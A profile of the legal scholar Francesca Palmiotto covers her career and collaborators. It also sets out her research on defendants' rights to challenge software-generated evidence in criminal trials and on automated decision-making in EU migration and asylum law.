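# Francesca Palmiotto: career and research on AI, fair trials and fundamental rights

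## Training, posts and collaborators

Francesca Palmiotto is a legal scholar who works on artificial intelligence and fundamental rights in Europe. She studies how public authorities rely on software to build a case against someone or make a decision about them. For example, a prosecutor may present a facial recognition match as evidence, or an asylum office may use data from an applicant's phone to check where they come from. The person affected often cannot find out how the software reached its output, because its maker may keep the code secret, the defence lawyer may lack the expertise to examine it, or the system may be too complex for anyone to explain fully. Researchers call this algorithmic opacity. Much of Palmiotto's work is about which rights a person can use against it, first in criminal trials and later in migration and asylum procedures.

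Since 2024 she has been Assistant Professor of Law at IE University in Spain, where she teaches criminal law and a course on AI and law. Her IE University staff page still listed that post in late November 2026. In 2025 she joined the Board of Trustees of Fair Trials Europe, which campaigns for the rights of people accused of crimes, and she advises the organisation on the use of AI in criminal proceedings. She also trains practising lawyers, working with the Academy of European Law and the European Council on Refugees and Exiles, an alliance of organisations that defend refugees' rights.

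### Degrees and posts

Palmiotto graduated magna cum laude from the University of Turin in 2017 with a combined bachelor's and master's degree in law. Her master's thesis won the Luigi Tuttolomondo prize for dissertations on criminal procedure, according to *Francesca Palmiotto Ettorre*, her profile at LSTS, a Brussels research group she later visited. She also attended a separate graduate school, where she wrote a thesis on mathematical models of electoral systems. She knows some programming.

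In 2018 she received a master of laws in comparative, European and international law from the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university in Florence. The same year she worked briefly as a trainee at an Italian criminal law firm, Studio Legale Anfora. IE University lists no other legal practice for her.

She wrote her doctorate at the EUI under Deirdre Curtin, a professor of European law, and worked there as a research assistant in 2019 and 2020. She also took part in two of the institute's research projects, "Un-owned Data" at its Robert Schuman Centre and CLAUDETTE. CLAUDETTE set out to build machine-learning software that analyses consumer contracts and privacy policies to make breaches of consumer and data protection law easier to find. According to the University of Bologna, two law professors led the project in cooperation with engineers from Bologna and from Modena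 and Reggio Emilia. Palmiotto has some experience of a project that builds legal AI, which is less common among lawyers who write about its risks.

In 2022, her fourth year as a doctoral researcher, she visited the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), whose LSTS group studies law, science, technology and society. She planned to work on the contestability of automated decision-making, meaning whether and how a person can challenge a decision that software has made or helped to prepare. The topic extended beyond criminal trials and was related to the work she was about to start in Berlin.

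She defended her thesis, *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of criminal trials*, on 23 January 2023. Its working title was "Transparent Automated Evidence", but the finished thesis covers more than transparency. It argues that AI-generated evidence changes who takes part in a trial and where evidence is tested, and that the defence needs access to experts as well as to information. The EUI has embargoed the full text until 2027, but the second chapter draws on her 2021 essay "The Black Box on Trial".

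By the time of the defence, she already had her next job, as a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for Fundamental Rights of the Hertie School, a graduate school of governance in Berlin. From 2022 to 2024 she worked there on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees (AFAR), a project on the use of new technologies in migration and asylum decisions. AFAR began in 2021 and, according to the Hertie School, received €1.5 million from the Volkswagen Foundation. In their *Introduction to the Symposium on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cathryn Costello and Mirko Duković name Palmiotto as the first postdoctoral researcher to join the project and say she took the lead on its database of court cases about automated systems.

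Sources differ on how senior her role was. IE University writes that she was "co-leading" AFAR. The University of Warwick's page *Derya Ozkul* lists one leader and four co-leaders, and Palmiotto is not among them. The Hertie School's announcement lists the same five people as principal investigators. She most likely ran parts of the research in Berlin without formally heading the project.

In 2024, while still at the Hertie School, she was also a fellow of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, attached to "The Evolving Digital Society", according to the institute's profile of her. She moved to IE University the same year.

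Her link with the Hertie School continued after her postdoctoral job ended. In June 2025 the school's *Protecting the Digital Rights of Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (2025), a report on a conference panel, introduced her as both Assistant Professor at IE University and "AFAR Research Fellow". The hello.cv profile *Francesca Palmiotto Ettorre*, which lists her publications, also has a "Research Fellow" entry for the Hertie School, separate from the postdoctoral one. IE University lists no Hertie post after 2024, which suggests that the fellowship was an affiliation with the project rather than a second job. It is unclear when the affiliation ended. AFAR held its final conference in September 2025, and in November Costello and Duković wrote that the project was nearing its formal end.

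### Supervisor, examiners and co-authors

Curtin, who supervised Palmiotto's doctorate, specialises in the accountability and transparency of European institutions. In a 2025 seminar titled *Cracking AI Secrecy*, she and Tommaso Fia of the University of Tübingen described AI secrecy as a legal architecture, a body of rules that lets governments and companies keep the development and use of AI out of view. They used EU migration governance as their test case and distinguished political from private secrecy. Palmiotto's thesis also treats secrecy as a distinct theme, giving particular weight to the commercial interests that software suppliers bring into a trial.

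Three other professors sat with Curtin on the examining board. One was Mireille Hildebrandt of the VUB, who studies how automated decisions and machine learning affect the rule of law. She was co-director of LSTS from 2019 to 2024, according to LSTS's *Mireille Hildebrandt*, so she held the post during Palmiotto's visit.

Serena Quattrocolo, then at the Università del Piemonte Orientale, had published *Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings* (2020), the book closest in subject to Palmiotto's thesis. The book covers the use of AI to gather evidence and "predictive justice", the use of AI to forecast reoffending or court rulings. On evidence, the main focus of Palmiotto's thesis, Quattrocolo uses the case law of the European Court of Human Rights to ask when a court should admit machine-generated evidence and when it can rely on it.

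The fourth examiner, Giovanni Sartor, teaches legal informatics at Bologna and the EUI. The European University Institute's *Giovanni Sartor* lists computable models of legal reasoning among his interests. Palmiotto had worked on CLAUDETTE, which he led with Hans Micklitz, before he examined her.

Natalia Menéndez González was a fellow doctoral researcher at the EUI, also under Curtin, and is now an assistant professor at CUNEF Universidad in Spain. Her thesis, *Cultured proportionality* (2025), is about facial recognition and the principle of proportionality, under which an intrusion on rights must go no further than its purpose justifies. She analysed 48 opinions and decisions of European data protection authorities and interviewed 25 of their current and former members. She and Palmiotto wrote *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* (2023), a case note on *Glukhin v.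 Russia*, the first judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on facial recognition.

Palmiotto's main co-author from the Berlin years is Derya Ozkul, a sociologist who spent more than five years at Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre and is now Associate Professor at Warwick. AFAR grew out of Ozkul's earlier research on refugee recognition, in which she kept coming across automated tools. Ozkul and Costello wrote the funding application, and Ozkul then led the project's survey of the technologies in use across Europe. She and Palmiotto have published together twice. Their 2023 commentary is on a German ruling about the extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones. "Climbing a Wall", an article in the *German Law Journal*, is on strategic litigation, in which people bring cases to change law or practice beyond their own dispute.

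Costello, who led AFAR, is a scholar of refugee and migration law. She co-directed the Hertie School's Centre for Fundamental Rights from 2020 to 2023 and now holds a chair at University College Dublin, according to the University of Oxford's *Cathryn Costello*. She and Palmiotto have been working out which administrative tasks are suitable for automation. In late 2025, Costello and Duković said that this work was still under way and that answering the question had turned out to require a close study of what AI can do.

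The remaining principal investigators ran teams elsewhere:

- Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, a specialist in migration and refugee law at the University of Copenhagen, whose team studied digital evidence and the assessment of asylum seekers' credibility.
- Iris Goldner Lang, professor of EU law at the University of Zagreb, whose team examined fundamental rights at the EU's external borders.
- Martin Ruhs, professor of migration studies at the EUI, whose team researched what people perceive as fair.

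Nearly all of these collaborators are lawyers or social scientists, which Costello and Duković consider a shortcoming of AFAR. On Verfassungsblog, they regret that computer scientists had no formal role and advise other legal scholars to involve computer scientists and philosophers from the start.

### Editorial work and publications

In 2020 Palmiotto co-founded *The Digital Constitutionalist*, or DigiCon, a blog on the constitutional questions that digital technology raises, and she is still one of its editors. The other founders include Menéndez González; Giovanni De Gregorio, who wrote a 2022 book on digital constitutionalism in Europe; and Francisco de Abreu Duarte, who also designed the website, according to the Hertie School's *Book presentation*.

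"Digital constitutionalism" is a loose term for work on how constitutional limits on public power should apply when states and private companies exercise power through technology. In November 2021 DigiCon helped to organise a conference on the subject at the EUI. According to the announcement, *Towards Digital Constitutionalism* (2021), scholars still disagreed substantially about the term's definition and scope. Palmiotto also convenes an interest group on the subject within the International Society of Public Law, alongside Sartor, Micklitz, De Gregorio, Menéndez González and others (ICON•S, *Digital Constitutionalism*). Her own posts for the blog focus more on procedure, including one on the right to contest automated decisions and another on criminal evidence in cases about self-driving cars.

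Palmiotto co-edited *Sovereignty, technology and governance after COVID-19* with De Abreu Duarte, and Hart published it in September 2022. The book considers how Europe might reorganise after the pandemic, and it links the growing authority of technical experts to governments' choice of technological solutions. Palmiotto's chapter is about contact-tracing apps and the public governance of algorithms. Curtin wrote on transparency in executive government, Menéndez González on facial recognition, and Fia on data governance, so the volume came largely from the EUI circle in which Palmiotto trained.

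In 2024, Palmiotto published *Criminal investigations, access to data and fundamental rights* in the *Common Market Law Review*, a leading journal of EU law. The twelve-page article discusses the role of judicial review after *Procura*, a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on prosecutors' access to phone records. She lists it on hello.cv, and on 5 December 2024 she announced on the social network Bluesky that the journal's new issue carried her reflections on judges' role in digital investigations. She has also written in Italian on computer investigations and privacy, for the journal *La Legislazione Penale*. Both pieces concern how investigators obtain data, which happens before the stage her thesis examines.

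Three books are in preparation, according to IE University:

- *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Procedure: Rights, Rules and Principles*, her first monograph, for which the university names no publisher.
- *The Law of Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, a textbook with one or more co-authors, under contract with Oxford University Press.
- *The Research Handbook on AI and Human Rights*, her second co-edited volume, under contract with Edward Elgar.

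As of November 2026 the university gave no publication dates and did not identify her co-authors or co-editors.

### The laws on which her work draws

Five European legal instruments recur throughout Palmiotto's research. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and Article 6(3)(d) is the basis of the right to confrontation, which allows accused people to challenge the evidence against them and test its reliability. The European Court of Human Rights does not apply Article 6 to decisions on asylum or deportation, so the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights matters more there. Article 41 of the Charter covers good administration, including the right to a hearing, to see one's file and to receive reasons, while Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before a court. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal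 data, and its Article 22 restricts automated decisions that involve no meaningful human participation and have legal or similarly significant effects. When police and prosecutors process personal data to investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, banning certain practices and imposing duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, a category for systems that may harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

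## Doctoral research: can a defendant challenge evidence produced by software?

Prosecutors often rely on software output to prove facts, such as a location from a phone, a DNA match or a breath-alcohol reading. In her doctoral research, Palmiotto examines whether an accused person can test that output as they could test a human witness's testimony. She set out the problem on the blog of the Robotics and AI Law Society in September 2019 and developed it in a paper for a workshop at Maastricht University in January 2020. She also wrote "The Black Box on Trial", a chapter in Ebers and Cantero Gamito's *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms* (2021). Until the embargo on her thesis ends, its abstract and these earlier publications are the main public sources for her argument.

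### From software output to a right to test it

Palmiotto (2020), in *Regulating Algorithmic Opacity in Criminal Proceedings*, distinguishes decision-support algorithms, which inform an official's decision, from "algorithmic evidence", which is software output that helps to prove what happened. COMPAS, a decision-support algorithm, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some American judges consult it when sentencing. Such tools were very rare in European criminal justice at the time. The only one she identified was HART, which police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Algorithmic evidence, which she later called automated evidence, was already common in Europe and is the subject of her research.

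She divides automated evidence by what the software does. Computer-derived evidence is data that already exists, such as the messages or GPS positions on a phone, which investigators extract with forensic software. Computer-generated evidence is new information that a program produces from an input, such as a biological sample or a face in a video. She compares this second kind to expert evidence. A defendant challenging a GPS position mainly needs to check whether the software copied the data accurately and lawfully, while one challenging a DNA match also needs to know whether the method of calculation is sound.

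In both cases, flawed software can produce flawed evidence. STRmix, a program that courts in several countries have relied on, calculates how likely a DNA profile is to belong to one person rather than another. In 2015, a partial inspection of its source code revealed errors. According to Palmiotto, the errors reduced the probability of a match with the defendant.

In her 2019 blog article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Challenge to the Rights of the Defense*, Palmiotto argues that a software flaw can also make evidence unlawful. That March, researchers discovered Exodus, spyware hidden in harmless-looking phone apps that had infected hundreds of people in Italy. The company suspected of making it had won an Italian police tender for an interception system in 2017. Italian law lets police hack a specific device with a judge's permission, but the software must check that it has reached the right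 target, and police must remove it afterwards. Exodus had no such check, offered functions that the law prohibited, left phones open to other attackers and remained on the phones after use.

In 2019 Palmiotto wrote that it was still unclear whether Italian police had used Exodus. Her 2020 paper describes it as a tool they used, but names no trial in which prosecutors relied on it. The example therefore illustrates a risk rather than a documented wrongful conviction.

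Palmiotto next turns to the right to confrontation. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v UK* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that defendants must be able to test whether the evidence against them is truthful and reliable. The case concerned human witnesses who had not testified at trial. Palmiotto extends the principle to software because the Court interprets "witness" broadly and a program's output, like testimony, can contain claims that a court may accept as true. On her reading, the right applies when the prosecution uses automated evidence at trial or on appeal and a conviction could rest on it to a material degree.

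The extension is plausible, but *Al-Khawaja* does not settle it. The closest Strasbourg case she cites, *Georgios Papageorgiou v. Greece* (2003), concerned access to original documents and computer files, which is narrower than access to a program's workings.

Algorithmic opacity, which can also stem from official secrecy or the protection of other people's privacy, prevents defendants from testing the evidence as the right requires. In her 2019 article, Palmiotto calls this a "knowledge problem" and concludes that procedural law has to compensate for it. She suggests access to source code and documentation, written answers about how the machine works, cross-examination of the person who used it and testimony from its programmers.

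### The Minnesota breathalyser cases

Her fullest example is a series of cases in the US state of Minnesota, in which defendants asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a machine that measures alcohol in breath. They argued that the machine's report acted as a witness against them. They could not find out how the machine had reached its result by questioning the person who had administered the test.

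The defence obtained the code. Palmiotto recounts that the analysis found that power surges and interference from mobile phones could cause errors the machine failed to detect. It also found defects in the way the machine tested itself and reported faults.

The machine also used an assumed ratio to estimate the alcohol in someone's blood, multiplying the concentration in their breath by 2,100. This ratio does not hold for everyone. A person's actual blood-alcohol level is the reported level multiplied by their own ratio and divided by 2,100.

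Suppose the machine shows 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. If the person's ratio is 1700:1, the actual level is 0.08 × 1,700 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.065. If it is 2400:1, the actual level is about 0.091. The reading is nearly a quarter too high in the first case and too low in the second, even though the program worked as its designers intended.

A manufacturer could publish the ratio in a manual, so a defendant would not necessarily need the source code to question it. The self-testing defects make a stronger case for disclosure, because the operator would have no reason to know about them. Neither finding proves that a particular reading was wrong, and in 2012 the Minnesota Supreme Court largely upheld the machine's reliability. The cases show what disclosure allows a defendant to examine, which is what Palmiotto's argument requires, but they do not show that disclosure will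 change the verdict.

### Why data protection law does not fill the gap

European data protection law gives people some rights over automated processing, but Palmiotto finds them inadequate for criminal trials. The relevant law is the Law Enforcement Directive, whose Article 11 restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Automated evidence, such as a breathalyser reading, generally falls outside the article because it is not a decision and the judge or jury who relies on it is human.

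The Directive's rights to information are also weak. Unlike the GDPR, it gives people no right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and it allows states to restrict access to personal data to protect an investigation or other people's rights. Palmiotto attributes this to the Directive's purpose, which is to protect privacy. Criminal investigations routinely override privacy, whereas a defendant who wants to test evidence is exercising a right to a fair trial. She therefore looks to criminal procedure for a solution.

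Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law at the University of Basel, sees more use in data protection law. In *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2026), she suggests that courts could draw on its requirement that data be accurate when they develop standards for reliable evidence. She also thinks a right to an explanation could help the defence if courts interpret it for that purpose. But she agrees that data protection offers limited help in criminal cases, where defendants have traditionally had little privacy. Her proposals depend on courts giving the existing provisions a new role, so most of Palmiotto's objection still applies.

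### Electronic evidence from other countries

The defence faces further obstacles when evidence comes from abroad. A suspect's messages may be stored on a server in another country, and the lawyer may have to deal with foreign law, documents in another language and unfamiliar methods of collecting evidence. Palmiotto believes the EU is well placed to set common rules for such cases.

In April 2018 the European Commission proposed orders requiring service providers to preserve or hand over electronic evidence, wherever they stored it. Palmiotto criticised the drafts for neglecting the quality of the evidence. A defendant could contest whether an order was lawful, necessary and proportionate, but the drafts set no technical standards for collecting the data. Police would therefore have to trust the provider, and the defence would have to trust both. She accepted that the proposals were too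 narrow to harmonise all the rules on digital evidence, but thought they might be a missed opportunity to protect the defence.

The EU adopted the package in July 2023. Gless explains that it lets judicial authorities request electronic evidence directly from a provider in another member state, and that the provider must respond quickly. The rules cover electronic evidence in general and don't specifically address AI. Gless criticises the lack of standards of proof for AI-generated evidence and notes that each country still decides for itself whether evidence is admissible and reliable.

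### Three changes to the criminal trial

In the thesis, Palmiotto moves from the right to confrontation to the trial as a whole. She claims that the use of AI to generate evidence transforms it in three ways:

- New actors enter the trial and bring commercial interests with them.
- The trial depends increasingly on experts to mediate between the evidence and the other participants.
- The examination of evidence moves from the courtroom, where each side can hear and answer the other, to places outside the trial where the parties are absent.

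The breathalyser cases illustrate these claims, although they involved conventional software. The defence needed code from the manufacturer and specialists to analyse it, and the 2100:1 ratio had been chosen long before any defendant came to court. Courts have relied on outside laboratories and forensic experts for decades, so some of this change predates AI. Palmiotto's claim is more convincing as an account of growing dependence than of a complete break with earlier trials.

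To preserve fairness, she proposes legal reforms to guarantee the defence access to information and experts. She wants EU law, human rights law and national criminal law to work together. The abstract does not specify who would pay for the experts or when a judge could refuse access.

### Is access to the software enough?

Palmiotto acknowledges an objection from the researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford that a defendant may see the code and still not understand the system. Lasagni and Contissa (2020), in *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters*, explain that this objection is particularly serious for machine learning, because the source code shows how the system builds its model from data, but not the final model that produces its results.

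They also describe a French case about Admission Post Bac, a system for assigning university places. Experts received the source code but could not reconstruct how the system reached its results, because they lacked the data it drew from other databases and a description of how those databases were organised.

Gless distinguishes three kinds of data, which helps identify where disclosure will be most useful. Raw data is a simple record, such as a temperature reading. Measurement data has been processed by an algorithm whose method people can follow once they know it. Evaluative data comes from more complex processing, often machine learning, and no one can fully reconstruct how the system produced it. A breathalyser reading fits her description of measurement data. Palmiotto's best example therefore involves software that experts can examine relatively easily, and its lessons may not carry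 over to facial recognition or other machine-learning systems. Palmiotto's demand for expert help partly answers this objection, but even an expert cannot always explain an individual result.

Palmiotto accepts that courts must weigh the defence's need for disclosure against trade secrets, privacy, legal certainty and the right to a trial within a reasonable time. Reviewing the source code separately for every drink-driving charge, for example, would be slow and expensive. She calls for procedural rules to balance these interests but does not set out a test for judges to apply.

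One way to reduce that burden is to check software before anyone uses it. Lasagni and Contissa propose certifying both the system and the people who use it, with public authorities taking part in or overseeing the process. In response to a call for evidence on software used in criminal proceedings, PROBabLE Futures (2025) recommended independent audits and a central body to accredit and monitor such tools.

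Certification would save defendants from repeating the same investigation, but it cannot show that someone used the tool properly in a given case. Lasagni and Contissa themselves cite a District of Columbia court that rejected a risk assessment of a young person over how the software had been applied, not over the software itself. Palmiotto gives the defence a continuing role in finding such errors, and argues that finding them can improve the software for everyone.

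Lasagni and Contissa also note that human decisions can be opaque. Juries in some countries give no reasons for their verdicts, and judges may rely on intuition when they assess future risk. This is a fair warning against holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. It is a weaker objection to Palmiotto's argument about evidence, because a lawyer can cross-examine a human witness even when the jury never explains its verdict.

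### Existing rules or new defence rights?

The central disagreement is whether courts can protect defendants by applying existing rules of evidence, or whether defendants need new rights.

*Al-Khawaja* gives some support to the first view. The Strasbourg court accepted that a conviction based decisively on an untested witness statement could be fair if there were sufficient safeguards. A court might similarly accept an opaque software result when other evidence supports it. Lasagni and Contissa see a partial parallel in *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing because other elements supported the decision. Corroboration can reduce the risk of a wrongful conviction, but it does not let the defendant find out whether the software was wrong.

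A research project at the University of Luxembourg examined the issue in Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The results appeared in Ligeti's *AI Evidence and Criminal Proceedings* (2026). In her chapter, Gless reports that courts generally tend to admit AI-generated evidence without much scrutiny of its validity or reliability.

Ligeti's *Unpacking AI Evidence and (Re-)Defining Procedural Safeguards in Digital Investigations* (2024), an earlier presentation from the project, describes how courts often refuse the defence the access it needs. American courts have cited trade secrets, while Dutch and British courts have found disclosure unnecessary for a fair decision. British courts have also objected to the cost. Even with access, many defendants cannot afford an expert.

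These findings support Palmiotto's view that a right to challenge evidence may be of little practical use without information and expertise. However, the Luxembourg project covers only systems that use machine learning, so it would exclude a conventional breathalyser, which her concept of automated evidence includes.

The project also identified a problem that her 2020 argument does not resolve. Police may use facial recognition to find a suspect and then ask an eyewitness to confirm the identification. The University of Luxembourg's *The digital witness* (2025) explains that the case file may mention only the eyewitness, leaving the defendant and the judge unaware that software guided the investigation. Palmiotto's version of the right to confrontation applies to evidence used at trial, so it may not cover the original match. Before defendants could challenge that match, there would have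 to be a duty to disclose that the software was used.

Ligeti lists five possible new guarantees: information about the AI tool, access to the tool, access to the full collection of data, an explanation of the forensic methods and results, and digital forensic assistance. These closely resemble the access to information and experts that Palmiotto seeks. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* goes further on design by proposing to build defence rights into the technology as well as EU legislation.

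Gless sees a larger role for the courts. She suggests that the European Court of Human Rights could adapt Article 6 to AI through new judgments, or that the Council of Europe could agree common standards. She argues that a court must exclude evidence when deciding guilt if it can neither give the defence sufficient access nor validate the evidence another way. Ligeti also sees European courts becoming more protective, with some recognising new defence rights.

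In Dutch cases involving Hansken, a system for searching large collections of seized data, defence lawyers questioned whether the system was reliable and unbiased. The courts rejected their motions, partly on the ground that investigators had used Hansken only to view evidence they had already collected. Gless argues that under equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case, the defence should have a comparable opportunity to search the data with the same tool. Judges could derive that opportunity from Article 6 as it stands. If they continue to refuse it, defendants will need legislation that expressly grants it.

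## Research at the Hertie School: automation in migration and asylum decisions

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality. Officials examined higher-risk applicants more closely. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

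In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), Palmiotto uses this case to introduce a gap in EU law. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against solely automated decisions, and the AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Most of the software that migration authorities use falls outside Article 22 because an official makes the final decision, and some of it is also not high-risk under the AI Act.

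Her evidence comes from Ozkul's survey for AFAR, published in January 2023. Ozkul sent questions to parliaments and companies, interviewed officials and filed freedom of information requests. Ozkul found tools for many tasks, from sorting applications to recognising languages, and a person was still involved in most cases. Authorities often withheld information, so the survey probably missed some systems.

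The only fully automated decisions Palmiotto identified in this field were favourable ones. Norway, for example, automated the approval of some family residence and citizenship applications but left the others to caseworkers. She thinks Article 22 of the GDPR covers approvals too because, unlike the Law Enforcement Directive, it does not require an adverse effect. On her reading, oddly, someone approved by software has more protection under Article 22 than someone refused by an official after software has cast doubt on them.

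### The SCHUFA judgment

A decision signed by an official can still fall under Article 22. For a decision to fall outside it, guidelines from European data protection authorities require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant data. Palmiotto draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), a review of more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and other documents, to show that whether human involvement is sufficient depends on context. Regulators have looked at staff training, reporting lines and internal procedures.

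The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that, on that argument, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had not taken the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

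The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. Software had produced the score, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a score plays such a "determining role", Article 22 applies to the agency that calculates it, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but doubts that the test will work as well elsewhere. In SCHUFA, clear evidence showed that the banks exercised little discretion. An asylum official may weigh an interview, identity documents and a software report together, and it may be impossible to tell which of them determined the outcome. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that even in SCHUFA the national court had to establish what role the score had played. The test depends on how officials behave, and the authority usually holds that information.

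### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Palmiotto therefore proposes asking what officials use the output for. She distinguishes automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence.

Automated triage determines how an authority handles its cases. The UK used it for the EU Settlement Scheme, which let European residents apply to stay after Brexit. The scheme had received more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023. Software graded each case by complexity and assigned it to a caseworker with suitable experience. The European Commission regards such tools as low-risk because an official who receives the wrong case can pass it on. Palmiotto compares them to hospital triage, where a wrong colour code can delay urgent care. The main right at stake is non-discrimination, because biased sorting can lead to slower or harsher treatment for some groups. Her comparison suits the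 visa tool better than the Settlement Scheme, for which she gives no example of harm.

Automated suspicion singles people out for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used software to detect sham marriages by sorting engaged couples into green and red categories. One risk factor is the age difference between the partners. A red result can lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days. The tool engages the rights to private life and non-discrimination, but Palmiotto concludes that Article 22 does not apply because an official orders each investigation.

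Automated evidence helps to prove a fact relevant to a decision. Palmiotto brings the concept from her research on criminal trials. In Canada, a tribunal revoked the refugee status of Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh after a facial recognition comparison suggested that they were Kenyan, not Somali. The two women cited research showing that such software misidentifies Black women more often. In 2022 the Federal Court found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair. The main rights for people facing automated evidence are to see it and to challenge it.

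Palmiotto accepts that one system can serve several purposes. A sham-marriage assessment that first raised a suspicion may later serve as evidence, if an official consults it again when one of the partners applies for permanent residence. The line between triage and suspicion is less clear. She discusses the sham-marriage tool as an example of suspicion but lists it as triage in her overview. By her own criterion it belongs under suspicion, because its output prompts an investigation rather than merely routing a file.

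### When can software make someone a suspect?

Palmiotto uses three decisions of the Court of Justice to work out what the law requires of automated suspicion. Opinion 1/15 (2017) concerned a draft agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada, where authorities would analyse it before the plane landed. The Court objected that officials could act against passengers without any reason specific to them. It also noted that analysing unverified data with preset models produces many errors. It therefore required the models to be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory, so that they identified people who might be under "reasonable suspicion".

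In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court applied similar requirements to the automated analysis of phone and internet records. It also required a human to re-examine every positive result before the authorities took any measure against the person concerned.

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned the EU's system for screening air passengers. In the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, Biltgen (2024), a judge of the Court, recounts that five out of six people the system identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court held that the system's suitability essentially depended on human review, and that the reviewer's conclusion must take precedence over the software's.

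It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, because it might be impossible to find out why they had flagged someone. People must be able to understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do go, they and the judge must in principle be able to examine both.

Palmiotto stresses that the Court imposed these safeguards without first asking whether the decisions were solely automated. It asked what justifies acting against a person, and it required no less justification when software was used. She concludes that even automated suspicion must be individual and reasonable. Applied to the sham-marriage tool, her argument means that officials would need a reason to doubt a particular couple to justify a home visit, and a partner's nationality should not be enough.

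A statistical model cannot easily supply such a reason, since it gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. The human reviewer has to supply it, but may defer to the software instead. Palmiotto cites studies in which people tended to follow automated advice, but also a Dutch study in which civil servants were more alert to algorithmic bias after a scandal over childcare benefits.

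The rulings may also not fully apply to marriage or asylum tools, because they concerned mass analysis of travellers' and phone users' data for security purposes. As Biltgen explains, the Court excluded self-learning systems partly because the passenger-data directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. A court examining a marriage or asylum tool could accept Palmiotto's general principle without adopting every safeguard.

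### A dialect report in an asylum file

Germany's asylum authority, the BAMF, uses software to identify the dialect an applicant speaks. The program analyses a recording and produces a report, which might give a 60% probability of Levantine Arabic and 20% of Gulf Arabic. Officials add the report to the applicant's file and may use it to check where the person comes from.

The 60% is a probability about the applicant's dialect, not his nationality. Levantine Arabic is spoken in several countries, and an applicant from Kuwait, where people speak Gulf Arabic, may have learned it from a parent. An official who sees this result might still conclude that he is lying about where he is from.

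Article 22 would probably not help him. A refusal of asylum has legal effects, but an official takes the decision after considering an interview and other evidence. He could rely on SCHUFA to argue that the report was itself a decision. He would need to show that the report played a determining role, perhaps because officials almost always refused applicants whose dialect did not match their account. His own file is unlikely to prove this.

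The AI Act offers more. The software probably meets the definition of an AI system, because it infers a prediction from a recording, and the Act lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk. The provider might claim an exemption for tools that perform only a preparatory task, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and inferring someone's origin from their speech is arguably profiling. If the tool is high-risk, the provider must meet requirements on data quality and human oversight. After an adverse decision, the applicant can ask the authority to explain the software's role, but this does not entitle him to examine the program.

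Under Palmiotto's taxonomy, the report is automated evidence because the BAMF uses it to help establish his origin. The EU directive on qualifying for asylum then in force required authorities to assess evidence individually and in cooperation with the applicant. The right to be heard, which she links to Article 41 of the Charter, entitles him to know about the report and respond before the decision. Article 41 addresses EU institutions, but the Court of Justice applied the right to national asylum procedures in *M.M.* (2012). On appeal, Article 47 gives him access to his file and a chance to comment on the evidence.

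He could then explain how he learned the dialect, ask how often the software confuses Levantine and Gulf Arabic, and ask what accounts for the remaining 20%. If the standard in *Ligue des droits humains* applies, he and the court could also examine how the program works. Palmiotto wrote in 2024 that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gave individuals that much transparency.

Treating the report as evidence is therefore the most useful of the three routes for this applicant. Calling it evidence gives him no new rights, because he could respond to it anyway, but the label helps his lawyer find the relevant rights when the authority replies that the software did not make the decision.

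### Who goes to court, and what they win

People can use these rights only if they know that software was involved and can afford to challenge it. In "Climbing a Wall" (2025), Palmiotto and Ozkul examined whether EU data protection law helps organisations bring strategic litigation on behalf of migrants. They searched litigation databases, organisations' websites and Ozkul's survey for public-interest challenges to automated systems, and selected five:

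- the extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones in Germany
- a similar practice in the UK
- the UK's use of GPS ankle tags on migrants
- the Hyperion and Kentauros surveillance systems in Greek asylum camps
- a Greek coastguard tool for monitoring social media.

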